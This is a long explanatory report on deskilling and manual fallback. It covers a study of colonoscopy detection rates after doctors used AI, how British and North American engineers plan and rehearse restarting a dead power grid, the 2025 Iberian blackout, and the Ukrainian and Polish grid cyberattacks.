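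Other things besides AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors might have found less simply because they were busier and more tired. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which would help to settle this. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, though more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They concede that the steep falls at the two centres with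 the highest starting rates could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

In the last row of the table, the doctors detected less with the software on than they had without it a few months before, although this kind of software raised detection by about 8 percentage points in pooled trials. A heavier workload or different patients could explain this, since either would lower detection on days with and without AI. The result also fits the researchers' explanation that the doctors had become less attentive in general and the software made up only part of the loss.

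Osmani also doubts that somebody with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months. The doctors were also still using the skill, since they did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI. A change of habit is more plausible, such as waiting for the software's marks instead of searching the whole screen. A lost skill and a changed habit have the same result for a patient on an AI-free day, but a doctor might correct a habit within days of being told about it.

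### Norway and Japan

Later studies have not found the same drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

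| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before they had it. But the software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and there was again no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which doctors are most likely to miss when they search less carefully.

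The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a fall of 15 or 20% in the odds of detection would fit both. For the experienced Norwegians, the change in the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) had the best design for separating the effect of AI from other changes over time. One Japanese centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms and shared patients equally between the rooms for three years. The researchers analysed 4,712 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving without it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning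 and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but points out that it comes from one centre and that the study team included developers of the software. Because these doctors kept working without AI throughout, the study is good evidence that working without it half the time is enough to keep the skill, but it provides little evidence about doctors who always use it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after findings such as the Polish one as a "signal" that needs confirming. The Polish researchers agree. Replying to letters in the same journal, they called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper control groups.

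In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which does no harm as long as somebody preserves the skills needed when the software is off. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI and to schedule regular practice without it.

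If the software really adds 8 percentage points to adenoma detection, a clinic that switches it off for practice one day in twenty will miss adenomas in about 4 more of every 1,000 patients. If the practice prevents a 6-point drop in detection that matters only when the software breaks down, and it breaks down one day in a hundred, the benefit is less than 1 in 1,000. On those figures the clinic should leave the software on. The answer changes if outages last for weeks, or if doctors who stop searching for themselves also find less while the software is running.

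## Restarting a dead power grid: the procedure and its rehearsal

Railway staff practise degraded running whenever a track circuit breaks, but few grid engineers have ever restarted a whole grid. Great Britain has never had a nationwide blackout, according to the *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that balances the country's electricity supply. Evidence of how well its engineers could recover from one comes from written plans, tests of single steps, simulator exercises and computer models.

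### Why most power stations need a grid to start

A large power station needs electricity before it can generate any. In a coal or gas plant, electric motors drive the pumps that push water into the boiler, the fans that supply air, and the pumps for cooling water and lubricating oil. A large gas turbine also needs a motor to spin it up before it can burn fuel steadily. A 500 MW station can need 20 MW for all this, which it normally draws from the grid.

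Wind farms and solar parks need the grid for another reason. Most of them connect through inverters, which convert their output to alternating current, and most inverters must match the voltage and frequency already on the line, so they stay off when the line is dead.

A few kinds of power plant can start without electricity from the grid. At a hydroelectric station, the crew can open the water gates with power from a battery or a small diesel engine, and the falling water then turns the turbines. Small gas turbines and diesel generators start from batteries or compressed air, and some large stations keep one on site to start the main units. Batteries with grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage instead of following the grid's, can also do this in principle. *Control and Simulation of a Grid-Forming Inverter for Hybrid PV-Battery Plants* (2021) proposes using them with solar panels,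 based on computer simulation.

Under *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2010), from the US federal energy regulator FERC, a plant counts as a blackstart resource only if it can start without outside power and energise a bus, the heavy conductor in a substation to which lines and machines connect. NESO has contracts with stations that can do both, and with others that can't start themselves but stand ready to join once they receive power.

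### The order of a restart

The control room first has to find out what is dead, what is damaged and what is still running. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, describes the condition of the transmission equipment at this point as uncertain. Engineers then choose which local plans to launch. Each plan guides the first steps of building a power island around a particular station, and NESO, the network companies and the station's owner agree it beforehand.

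Staff also have to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect lines and transformers. If the breakers stayed closed, the first generator would have to feed every line and customer in the region at once and would trip within seconds. Opening them splits the network into sections that engineers can reconnect one at a time. Distribution companies, which run the local wires, divide their customers into blocks of demand for the same reason.

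Next the self-starting unit runs up to speed and energises its own bus. Engineers close breakers one after another along the cranking path, which consists of the lines and transformers that lead to a larger station. They may connect a few customers on the way, to steady the voltage or cope with the rush of current a transformer draws when it first receives power. The larger station uses this supply to run its pumps and fans, and may need hours to warm up before it generates power.

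From then on the crew adds load in blocks and raises generation to match. Such an island can run by itself for hours, but it is fragile, so engineers join it to its neighbours as soon as both are steady. Each island runs at a slightly different frequency. Before anyone closes the breaker between two islands, their voltages must match in size, frequency and the timing of their peaks, because a badly timed connection can wrench the generators' shafts. Most customers get power back only as the joined islands grow, but engineers reconnect some sites earlier, such as the terminals that supply gas to power stations.

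### An example with numbers

Take an invented hydro unit that can produce 100 MW and has to send power 100 km to a gas-fired station.

The first difficulty is that a high-voltage line stores and releases electrical energy many times a second, even with nothing connected at its far end. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in MVAr. Motors and heavily loaded lines use it up on a busy grid, but on an empty grid the generator has to absorb it by weakening the magnetic field of its rotor. If the generator can't absorb enough, the voltage rises until equipment fails or trips. *Optimisation and Comprehensive Evaluation of Alternative Energising Paths for Power System Restoration* (2019) states that the reactive power from all energised lines must stay below some fraction of what the running generators can absorb.

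Suppose this unit can absorb 45 MVAr and the engineers plan to use at most 80% of that, or 36 MVAr. The reactive power a line produces rises with the square of its voltage, so the choice of route matters a great deal.

| 100 km overhead line | Reactive power it produces | Within the 36 MVAr limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kV line at full voltage | about 58 MVAr | No |
| 400 kV line energised at three-quarters of its voltage | about 33 MVAr | Yes |
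| 275 kV line at full voltage | about 27 MVAr | Yes |

Restoring power along the biggest line, the obvious route, would fail. The same paper limits the number of lines in a row between the live area and the next station, because each additional line adds risk.

The next limit is on load. When a breaker connects a district, its demand arrives at once, but water takes a few seconds to speed up in the pipe above the turbine. Until it does, the extra energy comes out of the spinning rotor, which slows down, and the frequency falls with it. Suppose the rotor stores 360 megajoules at the normal 50 Hz and the crew wants to stay above 48 Hz. Stored energy goes with the square of speed, so the rotor can give up 7.8% of it, or about 28 megajoules. If the turbine's output rises evenly and catches up with the new demand after four seconds, the rotor has to cover half the new load for those four seconds:

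Largest block = 2 × 360 × (1 − (48/50)²) ÷ 4 ≈ 14 MW

That is about a seventh of what the unit can produce. The gas station's motors together need more than that, so its crew has to start them one by one.

Customers who have been without power for hours draw more than usual when it returns. Refrigerators and electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they are all at the wrong temperature and switch on together. Engineers call this cold load pickup. In the simulated restart in *DERs-Aided Blackstart and Load Restoration Framework for Distribution Systems* (2024), the extra demand falls roughly exponentially. If demand starts at twice the normal level, the crew has to pick a district that normally uses 7 MW for an initial load of 14 MW. If the excess then shrinks by 63% every half hour, the district would draw 9.6 MW after half an hour and 7.9 MW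 after an hour, and the operators would have to reduce the turbine's output to match.

A crew that forgot this and connected a district that normally uses 14 MW would pick up 28 MW of load. The rotor would have to give up about 56 megajoules, and the frequency would fall toward 46 Hz. Protection equipment would disconnect the unit before the frequency fell that far, the island would lose power, and the crew would have to start again.

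Overestimating demand also causes trouble. NESO expects that much of the usual demand may not appear after a national outage, and rooftop solar and other small generators make each block harder to predict. It says that forecasting demand after such an outage is under-researched, and it has approved a project on it.

The early blocks are the most dangerous. If a gas station with 1,800 megajoules in its rotors joined the island and responded as quickly as the hydro unit, the safe block would grow sixfold, to about 85 MW. In NESO's model, the first block has a 5% chance of tripping the whole island, and the risk falls as the island grows. The model also assumes that 12 local plans can start at once. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one island collapsed on its first block would be 46%, or 11% at NESO's target failure rate of 1%.

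### Batteries, telephones and nuclear stations

Substations keep batteries to power their relays, control equipment and breaker motors. Designs vary, but batteries without a backup generator are commonly sized to last eight hours. Once a battery is flat, operators can't monitor or switch that substation remotely, and a crew has to bring a generator or work the breakers with hand tools.

NESO assumes that SCADA will work for at least 72 hours, including at its important remote sites. Large power stations must show the same 72-hour endurance, including for their voice systems, by the end of 2026. By 2025, the owners of 60 GW out of 72 GW had confirmed that they would. In NESO's earlier modelling, however, a restart took an average of 97 hours to reconnect all demand. Most substations would regain supply well before the last customer, so the gap matters mainly at the edges of the network and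 after a restart that goes wrong.

Telephones may fail sooner. NESO has warned network companies and generators that mobile phones and landlines may last only a short time, and has asked them whether their procedures would cope. Every step above needs two or more organisations to agree on what to switch and when, so operators keep separate telephone networks with their own power supply and use satellite phones or radio as backup.

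Nuclear stations add another deadline because their reactors keep producing heat after shutdown, as radioactive material in the fuel decays. A reactor that makes 3,000 MW of heat at full power still produces around 200 MW just after shutdown and some 15 MW a day later, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Diesel generators on site can run the pumps for days, but they are the last backup, so grid planners restore outside power to nuclear sites early. The station can't resume supplying the grid quickly, since a reactor that has shut down suddenly may take a day or more to restart.

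### What people decide and what machines do

| Step | People | Conventional automation | Software that researchers or operators have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the state of the network | Decide which readings to believe and which plans to launch | SCADA shows breaker positions and alarms | Detection of false readings; displays of each zone's health |
| Open breakers | Check that nothing still joins the pieces | Relays and remote commands open most of them | Optimised switching order |
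| Start the first unit | Station crew check and start it | Governor holds the speed, regulator holds the voltage | |
| Energise the cranking path | Choose the route and voltage | Regulator absorbs reactive power; relays cut off faults | Recommended routes |
| Start a larger station | Station crew run the start-up | Plant controllers run the sequences | |
| Add load | Choose the size and the moment | Governor raises output | Machine learning to predict demand |
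| Synchronise islands | Judge whether both are steady | A relay blocks the breaker until the voltages match | Optimised choice of when to join them |
| Reconnect customers | Set priorities | Remote switching | Machine learning to group restart scenarios |

Most of the proposed software uses mathematical optimisation to search for the best route or order under stated limits. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of methods for local networks, describes a smaller role for machine learning, mainly in predicting how demand recovers. Machine learning is poorly suited to cold load pickup because long blackouts are rare and leave few examples to learn from.

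NESO is buying a Restoration Decision Support Tool that will recommend routes to control engineers and show the condition of each part of the network. NESO doesn't describe it as AI. The tool was due in October 2025 but was delayed to 2026. In its risk list, NESO rated the chance of not having the tool by December at 4 out of 5 but the harm at only 1, because engineers would continue to use manual processes. Ding (2025), in *DELIVER*, describes a study by the transmission company National Grid of whether a digital twin, a running computer model of the network, could support the same decisions live. NESO's machine-learning programme, Volta, which Woodhouse (2026) presents, concerns the normal scheduling of power stations.

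Losing every AI tool would therefore make little difference to a British restart today. That could change, since NESO expects the tool to play a growing role as the number of local plans increases. Engineers who rely on its routes may stop noticing when a line is too long for the unit feeding it.

Restarting the grid does depend on some conventional automation. The governor has to work, because in the example the frequency reaches its lowest point four seconds after the breaker closes. A person watching a frequency meter and turning a gate by hand would have to react almost perfectly for every block. Crews can replace remote switching by operating switches on site, if there are enough of them. NESO lists the difference between remote and on-site switching among the reasons some distribution companies reconnect blocks more slowly than others.

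### Testing and training in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory grid standards for most of the United States and Canada. Its standard EOP-005, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires every transmission operator to keep a restoration plan approved by its regional coordinator.

The operator has to show at least every five years that the plan would work. AESO's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2023), the version in force in Alberta, allows it to do this by analysing real events, running computer simulations or testing. The check covers whether the self-starting units can supply the real and reactive power that the cranking path needs. An operator can therefore verify its whole plan by simulation alone, without anyone closing a breaker.

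Physical tests mostly cover the first step, starting the units that can start without power from the grid. Under EOP-005, each of these units must be tested at least once every three years to show that it can start on its own and energise a bus. Control room operators get restoration training every year. Field staff whose part in the plan goes beyond their normal work, and the crews who start the self-starting units, must get at least two hours of training every two years. A companion standard, NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, requires regional coordinators to run two drills or simulations a year.

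Two hours every two years is very little, given how fast unused procedures faded in the laboratory. Switching staff already have some of the skills because they open and close breakers in their ordinary jobs, but those jobs don't include energising a dead line from one small generator. The two hours are a minimum, and the rule doesn't measure whether the staff can still do the task at the end of the second year.

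### Great Britain's deadline

The British government has set a target for restoring power after a total shutdown. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* says that by 31 December 2026 NESO must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. The five-day target was never in much doubt, since the modelled average was 97 hours, against 120 allowed. The 24-hour target was in doubt, because as of late 2024 the model put the average time to reach 60% in each region at 33.7 hours.

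NESO then tested in the model what would shorten it.

| Change | Cut in the average time to 60% | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|
| A block every 20 minutes instead of every 25 | about 9% | 30.7 hours |
| A block every 10 minutes | about 33% | 22.6 hours |
| First-block trips down from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 | about 24% | 25.6 hours |
| 500 MW from small local generators in each region | about 12% | 29.7 hours |
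| 1,000 MW from small local generators in each region | about 21% | 26.6 hours |

The resulting times are calculated from NESO's percentages. Only the ten-minute interval brings the time below 24 hours by itself, and NESO has since added it to the model's assumptions. All the distribution companies have told NESO they are confident they can manage it, but nobody has demonstrated it in a blackout. Even with an average of 22.6 hours, many of the simulated restarts would take longer than the limit.

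NESO seems aware of this. It rates the risk that its assumptions no longer match what the industry can do at 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and harm, the highest combination on its list. The working group that set the assumptions no longer meets. The next highest risk, at 3 for likelihood and 4 for harm, is a shortage of staff as people leave and workloads rise. One remedy is to let former control-room engineers keep their authorisation. This increases the number of authorised people, but how much it helps depends on how well they have kept up their skills.

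Some of the help will arrive after the deadline. New contracts for self-starting stations in the South West and the Midlands should take effect by August 2027. Only a few distribution companies will have a local restart zone by the deadline, and NESO doesn't expect larger zones before 2028.

NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation on changes to the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for everyone connected to the network, proposes requiring network companies to switch fast enough to match the generators. NESO had planned to have this requirement in force by the end of December, but by September 2026 it expected to send the proposal to Ofgem, the energy regulator, in late spring 2027. NESO calls the December date ideal but not critical for these changes, and says the distribution companies support the targets. The standard will therefore take effect on time, but for some months switching, the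 step that matters most in the model, will depend on the companies' agreement.

The same proposal would fill a gap in the written procedure. The code describes the local plans in detail but gives very little detail about the steps between them and a working skeleton of the national network. Seven new regional plans will cover those steps, and NESO intends to finish writing the plans before the deadline.

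It would also let the transmission company for England and Wales switch circuits back in without asking NESO each time, as the two Scottish companies already can. One member of the drafting group objected to the regional differences that would remain. A firm that runs stations in several areas from one control room would have to follow different rules for each during a blackout.

#### What the British tests cover

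By the time of its 2026/27 draft, NESO had completed 13 assessments of restoration stations and scheduled four more. The most thorough energised several buses, lines and transformers at different voltages, restored supplies and brought in a second generator. Most tests stop much earlier, and the most common type only energises a clean bus at the station. Tests that charge a dead line, or that connect to the live network at a distant substation, happen less often because they need outages, access and people.

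Safety equipment is one obstacle to testing. The relays that protect a bus detect a short circuit by its very large current, and one small generator on an isolated piece of network may not produce enough current to trigger them. Engineers have to fit temporary relays or change settings, which can keep a station out of service for a long time. In such cases, the English transmission company wants to test only as far as a circuit breaker. Some members of the drafting group asked for evidence that this limit was necessary, and they disagreed about whether the shorter test would give the same assurance.

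Field tests cover the first steps of the sequence fairly well but hardly touch the later ones, because testing the addition of one block after another to a weak island would mean cutting off thousands of customers to reconnect them. Engineers rehearse those steps in NESO's simulator, where adding the wrong block does no harm. The exercises have shown that they would be more useful if they ran from end to end and included the network companies. NESO scheduled a joint exercise on all the regional plans for 2026, followed by another to show that its control room can restore 60% of demand in 24 hours. It is also drawing on the 2025 Iberian blackout, according to Enlit World.

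NESO's other evidence is mostly declarations. In 2024 it received restoration data from about 14% of the generators and other users required to provide it. The response a year later was much better, and the owners of 56 GW out of 72 GW confirmed that they would complete every readiness activity by the deadline. NESO plans selective site checks in the coming years, but until then it mostly has to rely on owners' statements that their stations have 72 hours of endurance.

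### Restarting under attack

These plans assume that the control system shows the true state of the grid. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) on restarting a grid while an intruder is still interfering with it. According to Daily Energy Insider, its goal was to restore service within seven days of a major attack. DARPA (2021) gives the example of a dead substation that shows as live, so that nobody thinks of sending power there and a whole area may stay dark.

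The exercises took place on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, New York, with part of the island cut off from the outside supply. Defense One (2018) describes a seven-day exercise in November 2018, set in a country that had been without power for weeks. Grid operators had to bring electricity, substation by substation, from a utility that was still running to an important site without power, while security researchers tried to keep intruders out of that utility. CyberScoop adds that the crews started from a generator and that two mock utilities had to synchronise their systems. The lines were real and live, at 13.2 kV, as E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* reports, and the organisers kept adding obstacles to find where the tools failed.

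Michael Toecker, an engineer on the programme, said in Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island* that the planners assumed a long power outage and asked whether there would be any internet. Many security tools need both electricity and internet access. The Information Trust Institute's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* quotes Tim Yardley, who helped build the test site, saying that some of the tools relied on assumptions unlikely to hold in a real emergency. This finding, which came from testing the tools on a physical network with the supply cut, is probably the programme's most useful result for anyone planning a manual fallback.

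One of the more promising tools, described by T&D World, was designed for rural electricity cooperatives. It combines its own sensors with network monitoring so that operators can see the state of the grid when normal communications are down. Separate gauges serve the same purpose at a waterworks.

Plum Island tested how crews coordinate and work with instruments they can't trust much better than it tested electrical limits. The reactive power a line produces rises with the square of its voltage, so a kilometre of 400 kV line produces roughly nine hundred times as much as a kilometre of the 13.2 kV line used there. The crews therefore met almost none of the overvoltage problem in the example above. They also didn't have to reconnect a region of cold houses that would all draw power at once. A utility would need a simulator to rehearse both problems, and T&D World notes that no utility has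 yet attempted a real restart after an attack of this size.

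## Reports from real power failures

At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting power to more than 50 million people. Engineers in both countries had to restart a collapsed grid, something British engineers have only rehearsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout on its page *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. It convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026.

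### A collapse too fast for people

The grids went down in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report. Voltage in southern Spain rose until wind and solar plants disconnected themselves. Those plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised it further and triggered the next.

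Spanish control engineers could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do it manually. About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when swings in the grid were pulling the voltage too low, and they had no time to reconnect them. They had also called for another gas-fired unit in Andalusia to steady the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start, according to the Spanish grid operator's own account, *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025).

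Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short, worked as designed but was meant for a different kind of fault. A Spanish government committee, whose report was published by La Moncloa (the prime minister's office), thinks it may even have added to the overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines produce surplus reactive power. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. That seems right, since the three big losses of generation came within 21 seconds, too fast for even a well-practised person to respond. Human skill mattered in the hours that followed.

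### The restart

Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, describes two strategies for restoring power. Spain relied first on supply from France and Morocco and added self-starting power stations. Portugal began with two self-starting stations and got help from Spain later. The times below come from the Spanish committee's log, PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout* and Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid.

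| Spanish time | Since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35 and 12:43 | 2 and 10 min | Portugal calls on its self-starting stations, Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro |
| 12:44 | 11 min | French supply reaches the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | 31 min | Moroccan supply reaches southern Spain |
| 13:07 | 34 min | First Spanish customers back, 31 MW at Irun |
| 13:35 | 1 h 2 min | French supply reaches Catalonia |
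| 14:46 | 2 h 13 min | All Spanish nuclear stations have outside power |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | 3 h 38 min and 4 h 53 min | Two power islands running in Portugal |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | 5 to 7 h | Engineers join the main Spanish islands |
| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | Spain energises a first line into Portugal |
| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portugal's transmission grid complete |
| 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | All Spanish transmission substations live |
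| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95% of Spanish demand supplied |
| 14:36 | 26 h 3 min | Spain lowers the grid's status from emergency to alert |

About half of Spanish demand was back after ten or eleven hours. The committee gives the time as 22:30 in its text and after 23:32 in its log. Restoration also had setbacks. The supply from Morocco, initially 100 MW, cut out at 14:34, and engineers had to restart the southern island. At 21:39 they tried to connect another line to Portugal and found a faulty breaker, which delayed them for five hours.

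Spain's restart went much better than NESO's model predicts for Great Britain, but Spain had easier conditions. France could send it power over alternating-current lines within minutes, whereas Great Britain's links with its neighbours all run through direct-current converters, many of which can't energise a dead grid. The day was also mild and sunny. The same staff would find a restart harder on a January night if neighbouring grids were also in trouble.

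### Self-starting stations that failed

Spain's written plans divide the country into seven zones, in each of which engineers are to build an island around hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power. Several of these attempts failed during the blackout. Power Magazine reports that engineers had to re-energise Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia from neighbouring zones. La Moncloa confirms that several stations legally required to start without outside power couldn't do so stably and joined only when voltage reached them from elsewhere, which slowed the restart.

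Counts of islands therefore need care. Power Peak Digest reports that eight self-started islands were operating in Spain by 15:30, but an island operating at 15:30 may have failed by 16:00. The committee names Galicia among the islands that engineers created, but its log has no record of anyone connecting a Galician island to the rest of the grid.

Anyone planning tests needs to know why the stations failed, but there is little public evidence, and the committee's published report leaves out the details. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some units were difficult to start and that engineers couldn't keep some islands stable because they had no control over the renewable generation inside them. The blackout came at midday in spring, when rooftop solar panels produce a lot. When engineers energise a district, its solar panels soon begin feeding in power again. Suppose a crew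 connects 14 MW of demand to a small hydro unit and 10 MW of solar comes back a few minutes later. The unit suddenly has only 4 MW to supply, and it speeds up unless its governor cuts the water quickly enough. The crew may not see the cause, since most small solar panels don't send data to grid operators.

Testing a station can reveal the maintenance or training problem that keeps it from starting, but a test that only energises a bus would miss the planning problem that lets solar panels cause an island to collapse.

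### What people did and what machines did

Protection equipment automatically cut the lines to France and Morocco within seconds, which kept the collapse from spreading. After that, people chose which islands to build, asked neighbours for supply and decided when to join the islands together. Spain normally corrects small imbalances with an automatic system that adjusts the output of several companies' power stations. That system resumed at 00:06 with one company taking part, and three more had joined by 01:16. For the first eleven and a half hours, balancing must have depended on the stations' own governors, the connection to France and engineers' instructions.

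Customers are normally reconnected remotely, and this was the stage where manual work most visibly affected the timetable. According to La Moncloa, several distribution companies couldn't operate some substations from their control rooms, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to add load, so they had to send crews. Rural areas fared worse than cities because they have more substations, spaced farther apart, for the same demand.

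The crews then had trouble talking to the control rooms. Voice systems failed at distribution companies and power stations, while those of the transmission operators kept working. In at least one case, the trouble also affected the link between the national control room and those of the distribution companies. Engineers eventually solved these problems, but nobody has published how many hours were lost. All of this evidence concerns conventional technology (remote switching, telephones and generators), so it covers running a grid with part of its computer control missing, but reveals very little about running one without AI.

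### What the panel wants tested

The panel recommends that self-starting stations pass realistic tests every three years, including a spell of running an island. Digital Substation adds that stations should be retested after any significant change to their voltage regulator or protection. The tests would cover varied conditions, with particular loads such as hydro pumps or batteries. The island run is the valuable addition to what North American rules already require, because some of the Spanish attempts failed at that stage.

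The panel also wants grid operators, distribution companies and large users to train together at least every three years. They would practise adding load in steps, joining islands and deciding which station sets the frequency for the others. Three years is a long interval, given how quickly people in experiments forget procedures they don't use, and it seems to reflect a compromise over cost more than evidence about memory.

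The panel recommends that operators and important power stations have 24 hours of voice and data links that don't depend on public networks. Spain took 18 and a half hours to restore power to nearly everyone, so 24 hours would have covered this blackout with little to spare. Britain requires 72 hours. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

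### Ukraine, December 2015

The Spanish committee found no sign of a cyberattack in the Iberian blackout, but on 23 December 2015 Ukrainian engineers had to allow for intruders undoing their work. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway (2016) describe the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training body, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. Intruders opened breakers at substations of three regional distribution companies within about half an hour, and some 225,000 customers lost power. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours.

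To hinder recovery, the intruders also disabled substation equipment that relayed commands from the control rooms, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from their desks. They interfered with the control rooms' backup power, and bogus calls flooded a call centre, which kept customers from reporting outages. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back everywhere within about six hours.

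At the end of February 2016, the US government's industrial control security team reported that all three companies were still running under constraints. Kim Zetter, in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Wired, 2016), writes that workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months after the attack. Customers had power, but supplying it took extra labour.

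If each visit takes an hour including the drive, a company needs ten crews to reach 30 substations in three hours. Keeping one person at each of the 30 around the clock would take about 126 people working forty hours a week. Six roving posts, each covering five substations, would take about 25 people, but customers would have to wait for someone to drive over whenever a breaker trips.

Breakers that a person could close at the substation helped the Ukrainians, as did having enough staff who knew how to close them. Zetter quotes experts who think some American utilities would recover more slowly because many of their control systems have no manual backup. This is plausible, though nobody has tested it by comparing similar utilities. Automation was also recent enough in Ukraine that crews still remembered how to operate the breakers by hand, which may not be true at a company that removed its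 staff from substations a generation ago.

The crews' task was also much easier than a black start. The transmission grid above them was live throughout, so each closed breaker connected customers to a strong supply that was barely affected by the added load. Switching staff do similar work after storms. The case is good evidence that practised people can replace remote control at a few dozen substations for an afternoon, but not that they could rebuild a dead grid, which is what went wrong most often in Iberia.

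### When somebody is working against the crews

In an attack, unlike a breakdown, the manual fallback can also be a target. A second attack on Ukraine, in December 2016, cut power from a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour, until staff restored it by hand. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in a 2019 analysis that the intruders had also tried to disable relays that protect the equipment. A crew hurrying to restore power would then have reconnected lines with nothing to cut off a fault. The attempt failed, and Slowik's account of the motive is an inference, but the possibility means a careful crew should check the relays before closing a breaker. That would add minutes at each substation, and a longer delay if thirty had to be restored.

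False information does similar harm. DARPA built its Plum Island exercises around the possibility that a substation could appear to have no power while still being live, a problem that did not arise in the Iberian blackout.

Crews can also lock out an intruder by switching breakers to hand operation. Many breakers have a selector on their cabinet that blocks remote commands. Once a crew sets it to local, nobody can open the breaker through the network and cut off the customers it supplies. This works only if the selector is a physical switch, not a software setting.

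The main harm from an attack is the time it takes to restore remote control. After the Iberian blackout, remote control worked again as soon as the equipment had power and its faults were repaired, whereas the Ukrainian companies that were attacked needed months to restore theirs.

### Poland, December 2025

In January 2026, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* on the 29 December 2025 attack on the country's energy sites. Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the distribution companies but kept generating, and the heat supply continued, so the attack did not test recovery from a power failure.

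Both attacks therefore damaged the equipment that links remote sites to control rooms. In Ukraine, somebody had to close the breakers that had been opened. In Poland, the local controllers kept running, so nobody had to restore supply to customers. The Polish case shows that conventional on-site automation can keep working without supervision, at least for a while and in an otherwise healthy grid. It gives almost no evidence of whether Polish crews could run anything by hand.

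Losing contact with wind and solar farms would be a problem during a restart because engineers couldn't turn them down remotely. Uncontrolled renewable generation has already upset power islands in Spain, with no attacker involved. If a grid had to restart while dozens of farms were out of contact, crews would have to visit them and switch them off first, or leave their lines without power. Neither Spain nor Poland faced a restart under those conditions.

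### How these reports come to exist

Like accident reports, accounts of blackouts seldom cover the evenings when a control room loses remote switching and copes, so manual fallback looks worse than it is. But victims of an attack have good reason to publicise a quick manual recovery and little reason to describe a clumsy one. Ukraine is widely cited because the crews succeeded and outside investigators came. A company whose crews took three days to recover from a smaller attack might never have told anyone. This second bias makes fallback look better than it is, and there is no reason to think the two cancel out.

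Even a thorough inquiry depends on what the parties agree to share. The Spanish committee asked 67 organisations for permission to publish details of what they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 sent no authorisation. Ebre Digital reports that 33 generating companies let the Spanish operator pass their data to the ENTSO-E panel and eight didn't. The missing details include some that would be most useful here, such as why particular stations failed to start.

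People who do write reports have interests as well. The panel's two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout didn't affect, but its members included staff of the Spanish, Portuguese and French operators. The Spanish operator and a customer disagree even about a minor event that morning, the disconnection of transformers near Zaragoza. The operator suggests that their owner was slow to adjust them to a rising voltage, whereas the committee records the owner as saying that the voltage was too low. Given such disagreements, the parties' accounts of how well their own crews performed deserve some caution.

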